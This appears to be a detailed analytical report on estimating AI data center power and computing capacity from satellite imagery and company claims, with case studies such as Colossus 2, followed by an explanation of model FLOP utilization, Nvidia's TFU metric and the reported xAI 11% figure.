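Abilene is the site with the most evidence. Epoch AI compared six estimates of facility power per building, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. In September 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that six of the buildings amounted to 618 MW, or 103 MW each, which matched the IT power Epoch AI had listed. However, Crusoe, the company that developed the campus, had already reported 103 MW per building. Oracle's statement therefore confirms Crusoe's figure but provides little evidence about the accuracy of estimates based on satellite images.

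Colossus 2 is a better test of the images because its cooling equipment and turbines give estimates that don't depend on the chip count. For June 2026, the chips described in SpaceX's filing imply 946 MW of IT power, compared with estimates of about 850 MW from the cooling equipment and about 900 MW from the gas turbines. For the first Colossus, the Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, in line with an expected 300 MW. A range that wide would have fitted many other sites too. The study's author had also worked on Epoch AI's project, so this is not a fully independent check.

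Epoch AI's cooling-tower model estimated Fairwater's power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistically high for a building of that size. The fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, which do not evaporate water and remove much less heat per fan than cooling towers. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) now puts the first building at 369 MW, about a quarter of the original estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* reported 172 fans, each 20 feet (6 meters) across, a little larger than those at Omaha. An Omaha fan can remove about 15 MW of heat, but if all 172 fans serve Fairwater's first building, each supports only about 2 MW of IT power.

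Forecasts for Fairwater have also changed. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 gigawatts for the completed site, but warned that its estimates there were more speculative than most. The current projection is 2.26 gigawatts, but it covers only IT power, while the older figure covered the whole facility. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the current projection corresponds to 2.7 gigawatts of facility power, so the reduction is about 18%, rather than the 31% found by comparing the two published figures directly. Microsoft has also redesigned the later buildings, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction is due to error in the original forecast.

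Epoch AI says that its overall estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is 71 to 140 MW. Product specifications suggest that the cooling model alone could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch AI had another value to compare with, such as one from a chip count, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of that value. But the analysts had adjusted the model to fit those cases after finding larger errors, so it may be less accurate for new sites. The factor of 1.4 also applies only to power, and an estimate in H100e could also be wrong because of a wrong guess about the chips.

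Many sites are missing from Epoch AI's database. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's operating AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. It got this figure by comparing the sites it has found with its estimate of all AI chips sold. Coverage was about 15% in November 2025, when the database had 13 sites, all in the United States. It now has 99, still mostly American. Sites below 100 MW are easy to miss, and together they could hold a lot of chips. The database is therefore much better evidence of a particular site's size than of a company's or country's total computing power.

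### What images cannot show

The cooling model does not work for some buildings. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become rarer as racks use more power.

The chips are also out of sight. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. The Federation of American Scientists' study argues that the images are still useful for broad estimates of capacity, even though they cannot show equipment indoors. It adds that pictures taken before the roof goes on may show where the rows of racks will stand. Epoch AI's results partly support both sides. The images often give a reasonable figure for power, but the number and type of chips come from company disclosures or inference.

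Analysts can sometimes tell that a building is in use. At Horinger, Epoch AI relied on the colored smears that moving fan blades leave in images and on water vapor above the towers. Satellites that record heat may also help. One launched in March 2026 has a resolution of 3.5 meters, which is probably fine enough to show the heat from individual buildings. But chips give off heat whether they are training a model, running one for customers or testing an idea that fails.

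An image also cannot show which company is using the chips. Epoch AI names Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI division as users of Colossus 2, based on announced deals and company filings. For Omaha, where it has no such source, it lists Google DeepMind as the user and marks the entry "speculative".

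## What companies announce and what is running

Companies often announce the capacity a site will have later, while satellite images show what has been built so far. "One gigawatt" may mean a data center full of working chips, a campus with one finished building, or a plan that still needs a permit. To estimate training compute from announced capacity, an observer has to find out how much of it was running when training began.

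### What the figures count

Public claims about capacity can refer to any of five stages. Planned capacity is what a company intends to build, and contracted capacity is what a supplier has agreed to provide. Delivered chips have reached the buyer, installed chips are in their racks, and only operational chips can run jobs. A claim may also cover one building, a whole campus or everything a company owns.

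The largest figures companies announce are usually for planned sites. On November 27, 2026, Elon Musk gave the name Colossus 3 to a campus that SpaceX hopes to build in Cochise County, Arizona. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026), SpaceX has requested up to 6 gigawatts, almost five times the IT power of the largest AI data center running today. The figure is partly aimed at local government, because the county has yet to approve the project. The attorney general has asked the county to postpone a vote due on December 9, and SpaceX has pointed to $3.6 billion in grid upgrades.

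*Gigawatt site inventory*, an unsigned online list, gives about 1 gigawatt each for OpenAI's planned sites in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas. In February and March 2026, Epoch AI estimated that neither had any working AI chips. For a third site, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects 5.1 million H100e by the end of 2028. The planned IT power is 1,750 MW, so the projection assumes 2.9 million H100e per gigawatt, two and a half times what GB200s provide. It therefore depends on a guess about future chips as well as on the construction schedule.

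TensorFeed, an infrastructure tracker, lists Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana as "up to 5 GW", with a first phase of 1.5 GW by late 2027. The phrase "up to" makes 5 GW a maximum and doesn't commit Meta to reaching it by any date. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects 1,632 MW of IT power for the site in 2028.

Companies can also describe a planned site as the most powerful before it is running. In September 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that Microsoft had announced the "world's most powerful AI data center", its Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Epoch AI estimates that the site had no computing capacity that month. By mid-April 2026 it had about 450,000 H100e, but Amazon's New Carlisle site had about 690,000.

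A contract is firmer than a plan, but it may also cover chips that aren't available yet. A deal announced on June 5 gives Google access to about 110,000 of SpaceX's GPUs from October 2026 (Bavto, 2026). According to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), its agreements with Anthropic started in May with a gradual increase in capacity, and either side can end them with 90 days' notice. Contracts also make double counting easy, since the owner and the customer can each include the same GPUs in their totals.

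Chips that have been delivered or installed may not be working yet. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had delivered roughly 15 million H100e to customers over several years. That total doesn't show where the chips are or how many have power. Chips can also be installed months before they start running. Some racks were in place at SpaceX's Colossus 2 site in July 2025, but Epoch AI dates the first working cluster there to October.

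A company's total capacity doesn't show how much of it is in one place. SpaceX told investors in its second-quarter report that it had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. The total may matter to investors, since SpaceX rents out chips at more than one site. But it is a poor guide to the largest training run the company could carry out, because that depends on how many of the chips can work together.

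Musk's targets are even harder to compare. On the call about those results, he said that SpaceX's capacity should be closer to ten gigawatts than five by the end of 2027. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reported in November that SpaceX had raised its estimate to about 13 gigawatts. They describe that figure as new construction, whereas Musk's earlier target was for total capacity. They think SpaceX can meet the target, although they found only 3.6 gigawatts under construction, about a quarter of the 13, and more than 9 gigawatts of possible capacity.

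### The 80% rule

"Operational" has no standard meaning either. Epoch AI found that some companies call a site operational when it starts to draw power for operations, and others when its computing clusters first come online.

In its database of GPU clusters, Epoch AI treats a cluster as operational once someone could run a workload on at least 80% of it. A cluster can therefore qualify before its last racks arrive, and its chips count even if they are idle or divided among many small jobs.

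Whether a cluster passes the test depends on what counts as the cluster. In January 2026, Colossus 2 had an estimated 239 MW of IT power. It would have passed as a cluster of 110,000 GB200s but failed by a wide margin as a one-gigawatt cluster. Epoch AI deals with this by creating a new entry when an expansion substantially changes a cluster, so each phase has its own size and date.

Outsiders rarely learn exactly when a cluster passes 80%. By default, Epoch AI uses the first date on which it can confirm that the cluster was operational, which is often a few months after the actual date. Company announcements tend to be early, so anyone checking whether a cluster was available for a particular training run may have to treat the months between the announcement and Epoch AI's date as uncertain.

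Epoch AI uses a looser test when it studies how fast companies build data centers. It counts a site as "first operational" when documents or images give the first sign that it is running. It assumes this happens 150 days after workers finish the roof, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch waits for evidence of it. A site can pass this test with only a small share of its planned chips running.

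### Colossus 2

The gap between claims and working chips is unusually well documented at Colossus 2. Musk's company xAI, called SpaceXAI since it merged into SpaceX in February 2026, bought a warehouse for the site in March 2025. By May, Musk was saying the site would be the first gigawatt AI training supercluster, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Touts xAI's Colossus 2 As First Gigawatt AI Supercluster*.

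The headline of *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, September 2025) included the phrase "First Gigawatt Datacenter In The World". Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou counted 119 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW, or roughly 110,000 GB200s. They expected xAI to need more capital to buy the chips, and noted that chips start working later than the data center that houses them.

Musk clearly stated the number, type and status of the chips in the first cluster. TechSpot quotes him as saying that "110,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs are operational", which agrees with the number in SpaceX's later prospectus.

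On January 17, 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational and was the "first gigawatt training cluster in the world", with an upgrade to 1.5 gigawatts coming in April, Teslarati reported. Tom's Hardware soon reported, in *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, that satellite images suggested the site had only 350 MW of cooling capacity. That equipment could cool more chips than were then in place, so less than 350 MW was running.

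| Date in 2026 | Statement by Musk or SpaceX | Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| January | First gigawatt training cluster, operational | 278,000 H100e, 239 MW of IT power |
| April | Month of the promised upgrade to 1.5 gigawatts | 556,000 H100e, 490 MW |
| May | About 1.0 gigawatt at Colossus 1 and 2 together | No separate estimate |
| June | Target for the next phase, at least 220,000 more GB300s | 1,112,000 H100e, 946 MW |
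| September | 550,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 | No separate estimate |
| Late November | No new total for the site | 1,475,000 H100e, 1,246 MW |

The January claim does not hold under a different definition of power either. With a peak PUE of 1.4, Colossus 2's 239 MW of IT power means about 335 MW for the whole facility. Adding Colossus 1, which has 340 MW of IT power according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), raises total facility power to only about 810 MW. Colossus 2's total facility power passed a gigawatt between early April and mid-June, and its IT power did not pass a gigawatt until November, according to Epoch AI's records.

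The promised upgrade to 1.5 gigawatts was also late. In early April the site had about 0.69 gigawatts of facility power, less than half of that. By late November facility power had reached about 1.74 gigawatts, but IT power was still below 1.5. In August, Epoch AI expected IT power to reach 1.5 gigawatts in early 2027.

Colossus 2 was probably not the first gigawatt site either. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle passed one gigawatt of facility power by late March. In January, New Carlisle, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta all had more computing capacity than Colossus 2. Colossus 2 was not a gigawatt cluster at that time, so calling it the first would still be wrong even if Musk argued that the other sites were not single training clusters.

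SpaceX was more careful in its prospectus for investors, which said that the two Colossus sites "collectively provide approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power", according to *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*. Four months earlier, Musk had claimed a gigawatt for Colossus 2 alone. If "compute power" means the power of the servers, as Epoch AI believes, the two sites had about 730 MW in early April and 1,130 MW in mid-June, so about 1.0 gigawatt in May is plausible. SpaceX also kept a version of the older boast, claiming, according to Tunguz, to have deployed the first "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". Tunguz identifies that cluster as both Colossus sites.

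In September, Musk counted chips instead of gigawatts. The Russian technology site iXBT reported these totals:

| Site | H100 | H200 | GB200 | GB300 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 150,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 | none | 230,000 |
| Colossus 2 | none | none | 110,000 | 440,000 | 550,000 |

The count for Colossus 1 comes to about 276,000 H100e, the same as Epoch AI's estimate. iXBT says the Colossus 1 chips are installed, but its Russian wording for Colossus 2 could also mean that the chips there are planned. The chips described for Colossus 2 in SpaceX's prospectus add up to only 440,000, but Wccftech's *SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 over its mish mash of GPUs* gave "over 550,000" as the current number in the summer.

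If all 550,000 chips were working in September, Colossus 2 had about 1.39 million H100e by then. Epoch AI still listed 946 MW for the site in early November, then raised the figure to 1,246 MW later that month. The jump probably reflects when Epoch AI updated its record, and some of the chips may have started running much earlier. Musk's count would need about 1,240 MW, which is close to the new estimate, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI's sources for the site include Musk's statements.

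News reports then added a forecast by Sawyer Merritt, an investor and blogger, to Musk's totals. Merritt wrote that SpaceX would start to bring 220,000 more GB300s online the following week in a new building called Minihard, and that similar batches might follow in November and December, which would make 660,000 across the three batches. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, wrote that SpaceX was "nearing a total of 1.44 million in operation". That figure is the sum of Musk's 780,000 for the two sites and all three of Merritt's batches, though two of those batches were only possibilities.

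The late November estimate for Colossus 2 exceeds Musk's September count by only about 85,000 H100e, or some 34,000 GB300s. A full batch of 220,000 GB300s would have added about 556,000 H100e. The batch may have been late, or Epoch AI may not yet have counted it.

The site called Colossus 2 has also grown. It started in Memphis and later spread across the state line to Southaven, Mississippi. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) reports that in early November Musk announced two more buildings there, called Spam and Gun Range, due by the end of the year. A December figure for "Colossus 2" may therefore include buildings that no one had announced when Musk made the January claim.

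Even a correct total for Colossus 2 would not show how large a single training run is. Musk said in April the site was training seven models at once, according to Basenor's *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once*. SpaceX also now rents part of the site to other companies.

### Forecasts and what followed

Colossus 2 might be an exception, since Musk is known for ambitious deadlines. Outside forecasts are a broader test. In November 2025, Epoch AI used construction progress and the dates in permit applications to predict when several American sites would pass one gigawatt of total facility power.

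The outcomes in the next table are approximate. Epoch AI gives most of its later estimates in H100e, so these are converted to facility power using each site's current ratio of power to computing capacity and the usual peak PUE. The Abilene figures use the estimate of 147 MW per building. Delays are measured from the end of the forecast month.

| Site | Forecast for 1 gigawatt | When the site reached it | Delay |
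|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | Between February 9 and March 23 | Up to two months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Between April 6 and June 15 | One to four months |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | Not by late November (about 810 MW) | Nearly six months so far |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | Between May 23 and November 6 | Up to about three months |

The date ranges are wide because the researchers record sites only when new images or documents arrive. Abilene probably missed its forecast, though these numbers alone don't show that. About half of its eight buildings were running in late May, and in June Epoch AI expected the next big increase on November 1.

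Prometheus has the longest delay. It had about 760,000 H100e in late May, when Epoch AI projected 840,000 by late August and a million by October. The estimate in late November was only 770,000. Either construction slowed sharply or Epoch AI has yet to record the latest additions. Even at a peak PUE of 1.4, the highest it normally uses, the site's power would be only about 950 MW.

Some of these delays may be measurement errors. Epoch AI both made the forecasts and estimated the outcomes, and its estimates of IT power can easily be wrong by more than the gap between 950 MW and a gigawatt. For example, it forecast that Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, now listed as Fairwater Atlanta, would reach about a gigawatt in March 2026, and called this borderline. The current estimate corresponds to about 760 MW of facility power. Microsoft may be late, or the site may be smaller than first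 forecast.

These were also not company promises, so a missed date does not mean that the owner misled anyone. The forecasts of computing capacity were sometimes more accurate. Epoch AI's prediction for Colossus 2's power was a few months early, but in November 2025 it also predicted that the site would have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and the site reached 1,475,000.

Delays of a few months matter because the largest sites grow so quickly. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one AI data center had doubled every seven months since 2024. At that rate, the record grows about 1.8-fold in six months. A site that would have been the largest in May could be well behind the leader if it opened in November, even at its full planned size. A training run that starts on a fixed date also can't use chips that arrive late.

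### Opening in stages

Companies have good reason to open a large site in stages. Each building at a campus such as Abilene can have its own power and cooling, so the owner can use the first one while building the others. If billions of dollars' worth of chips sat idle until the whole campus was ready, they would lose much of their value, because newer chips soon outperform them. Epoch AI expected both Hyperion and Fairwater Wisconsin to open in stages, and criticized only the announcements that leave out the dates of each stage.

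Fairwater's first stage opened close to the expected date. Epoch AI had forecast March 2026, and the site had about 450,000 H100e by April 16. Epoch AI's forecast for the full site has slipped further, from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028.

Musk's companies have also delivered on large promises. Fortune (2024) reported that when Colossus 1 opened in September 2024 with 100,000 H100s, Musk said it would double to 200,000 chips, including 50,000 H200s, "in a few months". Epoch AI estimates that it had 200,000 H100e by mid-February 2025, and the September 2026 totals include the 50,000 H200s. SpaceX wrote in its prospectus that it would add at least 220,000 GB300s to Colossus 2, and Epoch AI estimates that it had done so by mid-June.

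Construction was also fast, although the figures depend on the start date used. SpaceX says that it brought the first cluster at Colossus 2 online in 91 days, against about two years for a typical new 100 MW site, according to *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*. But Epoch AI believes the first cluster was running by October, more than seven months after the warehouse was purchased. The 91 days must therefore start well after the purchase or end before the whole cluster was ready. Ontiveros and colleagues found that xAI took six months to reach about 200 MW of cooling, while Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months for similar progress.

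Outsiders often have much less evidence about each stage for Chinese developers. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reported in July that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt site filled only with Chinese chips. Z.ai had switched on only part of the site, although the headline suggests that the whole gigawatt was running.

The report also says Z.ai has several 10,000-chip clusters, but these could occupy a small part of such a site. If each chip needed about 2 kilowatts of IT power, roughly as a GB200 does, one cluster would use 20 MW, or 2% of a gigawatt. Even with every chip running, the site might have much less computing capacity than its power suggests. At the ratio of computing capacity to power estimated for Huawei's Horinger data center, one gigawatt of IT power would provide about 480,000 H100e, a third of the late November estimate for Colossus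 2.

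## How much of the peak speed a training run uses

A training run falls well short of its chips' combined peak speed even when every chip is working, partly because the chips wait for data and for one another. Developers report the percentage of peak speed that a run achieves as its model FLOP utilization (MFU). Published values for pretraining are mostly between 20% and 55%, but two values are often not comparable because they depend on which peak speed the developer chose and how it counted operations.

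### Model FLOP utilization

Google introduced MFU in its 2022 paper on PaLM, a large language model, according to NVIDIA (2026). The measure compares how many tokens a system processes per second with how many it could process if every chip ran at peak speed and did only the arithmetic the model requires:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

A thousand H100s have a combined 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so these chips could process at most 1.65 million tokens per second. If they process 660,000, the model FLOP utilization (MFU) is 40%.

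Developers measure only the tokens per second. They calculate the FLOP per token with a formula, and not all of them use the same one. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter leaves out part of the work of attention, which grows with the length of the text. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) includes that work and gets 57.9 billion FLOP per token for a model with 8 billion parameters and passages of 8,192 tokens, whereas the rule of thumb gives 48.2 billion. For the same number of tokens per second, the fuller formula makes the MFU 20% higher.

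Mistakes in the formula can matter much more. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job on 288 GPUs in Nvidia's fleet whose reported MFU was 54%, apparently one of the fleet's best. The model compressed its intermediate results to a quarter of their size before most of the calculations, but the software counted operations as if the results were still full size. With the correct count, the MFU was 18%.

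### Measures that resemble MFU

Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts every operation the chips carry out, including repeated ones. To save memory, developers often delete many of the forward pass's intermediate results and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. If a run repeats the whole forward pass, it performs about eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six, so its HFU is a third higher than its MFU, even though the extra operations don't train the model any further.

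People who work with these figures sometimes confuse MFU with HFU. An Nvidia team training a video-generation model on 256 GB200 GPUs reported an MFU of 26%, which rose to 33% when the team counted repeated operations. Pedersen and colleagues treat the lower figure as an error. But by the PaLM paper's definition, 26% was the MFU and 33% was the HFU.

The "GPU utilization" in monitoring tools usually means the share of time in which the chip was running any program, so a chip that spends most of a calculation waiting for memory still counts as busy. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that this figure can stay high while MFU drops. For example, a chip can have a GPU utilization of 95% and an MFU of 25%.

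MFU also depends on which hours the developer counts. Large runs stop and restart, and some MFU figures include these interruptions while others cover only steady training. Engineers separately track the share of time in which a run makes progress, often calling it "goodput". According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection AI's pretraining run for Beam on B300 GPUs reached 21% of the 16-bit peak in steady training and 18% with the warm-up after restarts included. Applying the 21% to the full length of the run would overestimate its training compute by about a sixth.

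### A worked example: DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model for outsiders to calculate the MFU. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.664 million hours of chip time on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s.

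The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified to comply with export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) lists the differences as lower 64-bit speed and slower links between chips in a server, so the H100's 16-bit and 8-bit peak speeds also apply to the H800.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chip time in seconds | 2.664 million × 3,600 | 9.59 × 10⁹ |
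| Speed per chip | 3.29 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.59 × 10⁹ | 343 teraFLOP/s |
| MFU against the 16-bit peak | 343 ÷ 989 | 35% |
| MFU against the 8-bit peak | 343 ÷ 1,979 | 17% |

The last two rows compare the same training speed with two different peaks, one for 16-bit arithmetic and one for 8-bit. DeepSeek trained V3 using 8 bits for much of the arithmetic and more bits where rounding errors would do harm. The 16-bit peak therefore understates what the chips could have done, and the 8-bit peak somewhat overstates it. DeepSeek uses the 16-bit peak for its own figures.

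Pedersen and colleagues calculate a blended peak for such runs:

blended peak = total FLOP ÷ sum over all formats of (FLOP in that format ÷ peak speed in that format)

If DeepSeek had done 90% of the work in 8-bit precision and the rest in 16-bit (a hypothetical split), the blended peak would be about 1,800 teraFLOP/s and the MFU would be 19%. Outsiders usually can't use this method because developers rarely publish the split.

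DeepSeek's own figures, which also use the 16-bit peak, are 39% and 44%. They are higher than 35% because they include attention, which the rule of thumb leaves out. Attention works on pairs of tokens, but in a model trained to predict the next token, each token can draw only on itself and earlier ones, so about half of the pairs are never needed. The 44% figure counts all the pairs, while the 39% figure counts only the needed half.

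The difference between DeepSeek's two reported speeds also provides a check on the calculation. The speeds are 432 and 385 teraFLOP/s per chip, so half the attention table accounts for 47 teraFLOP/s. Subtracting another 47 removes the rest of the table and leaves 338, within 2% of the 343 above.

The 35% may not account for interruptions. DeepSeek says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the total of 2.664 million chip-hours. The total could therefore have been calculated from the training speed and the number of tokens, without counting time when the run was stopped. DeepSeek reports that it never had to return to an earlier version of the model, so the lost time may have been small.

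### Nvidia's Tensor Flop Utilization

On December 4, 2026, Nvidia introduced Tensor Flop Utilization (TFU), which doesn't require counting the model's operations. Pedersen and colleagues at Nvidia had published the method in May as Overall FLOP Utilization.

TFU uses two readings from the chip, its clock speed and the share of clock cycles in which its matrix circuits, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores, are active. The clock speed matters because a chip slows its clock to limit power and heat, whereas the peak speed on the data sheet is calculated at the fastest clock.

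TFU = share of cycles with Tensor Cores active × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

The Tensor Cores on an H100 have a maximum clock speed of 1,830 megahertz for the formats common in AI. If they are active in half of all cycles and the clock averages 1,464 megahertz, the TFU is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. In one of Pedersen and colleagues' tests, an H100 multiplied large tables continuously and its clock averaged only 1,352 megahertz. At that speed, the chip could have reached at most 74% of its peak, even with its Tensor Cores active in every cycle.

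Because TFU doesn't depend on the type of model, an operator can measure it for every job in a fleet, including inference. It also needs no blended peak for jobs that mix number formats, since a busy cycle counts the same at 8 bits as at 16. But it counts everything the Tensor Cores do, including repeated forward passes and the zeros that software adds when a table doesn't fit the size of block the chip works on. This padding adds about 2–3% for large tables with convenient dimensions. Nvidia presents TFU as a stand-in for MFU, but it is closer to HFU in that it counts this extra work.

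TFU has matched MFU well in Nvidia's own tests. In a pretraining run on 6,144 GB200 GPUs, the two differed by less than one percentage point on average, and their correlation across the run's 174 jobs was 0.98. The match was looser for 608 jobs on an H100 cluster. MFU averaged 25.1% and TFU 25.0%, but the average gap between them per job was about six points. Some of that gap came from mistakes in the MFU figures, including the 54% that should have been 18%. When Pedersen and colleagues removed the 82 jobs affected by counting errors, the correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.78.

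A higher TFU doesn't necessarily mean faster training. Engineers on the GB200 run sometimes switched from a mixture of 4-, 8- and 16-bit numbers to 16-bit numbers alone while looking for faults. The chips did about as much work per second as before, but both TFU and MFU went up because the 16-bit peak is lower. Only the operator can read the counters, so TFU is of little use to outsiders unless the company publishes it.

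### Typical values for pretraining

*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports results from Nvidia's own H100 cluster and the MFU that Meta published for its Llama 3 405B model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, gives the speed of its much smaller runs. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports how fast Nvidia's training software can run a model with DeepSeek-V3's design. The table converts each result to a share of each peak.

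| Training run or test | Chips | Number format | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, Meta's actual run | 16,000 H100s | 16-bit | 41% | 21% |
| Llama 3 405B, Nvidia benchmark | 2,304 H100s | 16-bit | 54% | 27% |
| Llama 3 405B, Nvidia benchmark | 2,304 H100s | 8-bit | 86% | 43% |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 128 H100s | 16-bit | 56% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek's own figures | 2,048 H800s | Mixed, with 8-bit | 39–44% | 19–22% |
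| DeepSeek-V3, Megatron Core test | H100s | 8-bit | 37% | 19% |

The two benchmark rows for Llama 3 show that a percentage of peak speed can be misleading on its own. Developers normally compare a 16-bit run with the 16-bit peak and an 8-bit run with the 8-bit peak, so they would report 54% for the 16-bit run and 43% for the 8-bit run. The 8-bit run processes tokens about 60% faster on the same chips, even though its percentage is lower. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* notes that a 4-bit run can exceed 100% of the 16-bit peak.

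Newer chips don't always have lower utilization. Megatron Core reached 1,048 teraFLOP/s per GB200 GPU and 1,233 per GB300 GPU with the DeepSeek-V3 design, or 42% and 49% of the 16-bit peak. Both are far above the 21% that Beam reached on B300s, though Beam was an actual training run of a different model.

Better software can raise MFU quickly. In January 2024, a benchmark that trained a model of GPT-3's size on 128 H100s reached 34% of the 16-bit peak. By December it reached 54% on the same type of chip. Patel and Nishball attribute the entire gain to better software. An estimate that uses a two-year-old MFU for a current run could therefore be too low.

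No run is likely to come near 100% of the official peak. *Deep Ignorance* cites an estimate that an H100 can sustain at most about 795 teraFLOP/s when it only multiplies tables of 16-bit numbers. That is 80% of the peak, so the study's 56% is 70% of what the chip can achieve in practice.

Most of these results also come from people who had a reason to publish them. Averages across everyday training jobs are much lower. When Nvidia reviewed several of its internal clusters, MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks, compared with the 35–50% that Pedersen and colleagues call healthy. Only about a fifth of the work on those clusters had a reported MFU. The nine largest of the 608 H100 jobs used 5,888 GPUs each and averaged under 14% MFU.

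Nvidia's December post similarly reports an average TFU of 17.2% for language model training across 54.8 million hours of GPU time, and 30–40% for the best-tuned runs. These figures come from the post's AI-generated summary, so they may be inaccurate. But together with the internal review, they suggest that 40% is a sensible guess for a leading developer's main pretraining run and much too high as an average across all the work its chips do.

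### Reinforcement learning

MFU figures for reinforcement learning often cover only part of the work. Producing the model's attempts at tasks can take around 80% of the training time, according to *ReFlow* (2026), and developers measure the rest in different ways.

*Planner-R1* (2025) explains that VERL, a software package for reinforcement learning, reports MFU only for the periods when chips update the model. VERL compares the chips' speed in those periods with the H100's 16-bit peak and ignores the computation that produces the model's attempts. *ThunderSync* (2026) also uses the 16-bit peak, but it includes the time the updating chips spend waiting for attempts, though not the chips that produce them.

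Suppose 100 GPUs update a model while another 400 produce attempts. The 100 GPUs wait 80% of the time and reach 40% of their peak speed when they work. VERL's method gives an MFU of 40%, and ThunderSync's gives 8%. Dividing the same work by the peak speed of all 500 GPUs gives 1.6%, not counting the computation used to produce the attempts.

Developers try to avoid such waiting. In Beam's reinforcement learning, half of the attempts finished within about 12 minutes, but roughly 2% took more than an hour. In one step out of five, at least one attempt had taken over six hours. So Reflection let the chips updating the model continue with whatever attempts were ready. It also set time limits and discarded attempts that exceeded them, so some computation never contributed to the model.

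Nvidia expects lower TFU for reinforcement learning that involves many attempts, because memory bandwidth limits how fast chips can produce them. An observer who applies a pretraining MFU of 40% to all the chips in a reinforcement learning run will probably greatly overestimate its training compute.

### The xAI memo

In spring 2026, reports that xAI's MFU was only 11% led some readers to conclude that nearly nine-tenths of its chips stood idle.

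In a memo described in Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*, Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who had become xAI's president, called the training performance of xAI's computing "embarrassingly low" and said the company planned to improve it significantly within two months. The article gave no figure for model FLOPs utilization (MFU). The Information then reported that MFU had been around 11% in recent weeks, citing a person who had seen the data in an internal memo. It put xAI's fleet at around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs.

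In Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, Mujtaba converted the 11% into a number of chips, writing that xAI was using the equivalent of roughly 60,000 GPUs. But MFU compares speeds and doesn't show how many chips are working. Meta's 41% for Llama 3 doesn't mean that 9,400 of its 16,000 H100s were idle, since all of them worked on each step together. DeepSeek-V3's MFU halves when it is measured against the chips' 8-bit peak instead of their 16-bit peak, even though the number of chips used, 2,048, stays the same.

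No developer gets close to 100%, so it is fairer to compare xAI's 11% with its rivals' rates. A researcher at one rival told The Information that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to pass 40%, and called 11% "appallingly low". If both figures were calculated the same way, 550,000 GPUs at 11% do as much training as about 150,000 at 40%. That is still a serious loss, but it leaves xAI with two and a half times as much computing as Mujtaba's figure implies. Mujtaba also gives rates of 43% for Meta and 46% for Google, but cites no source.

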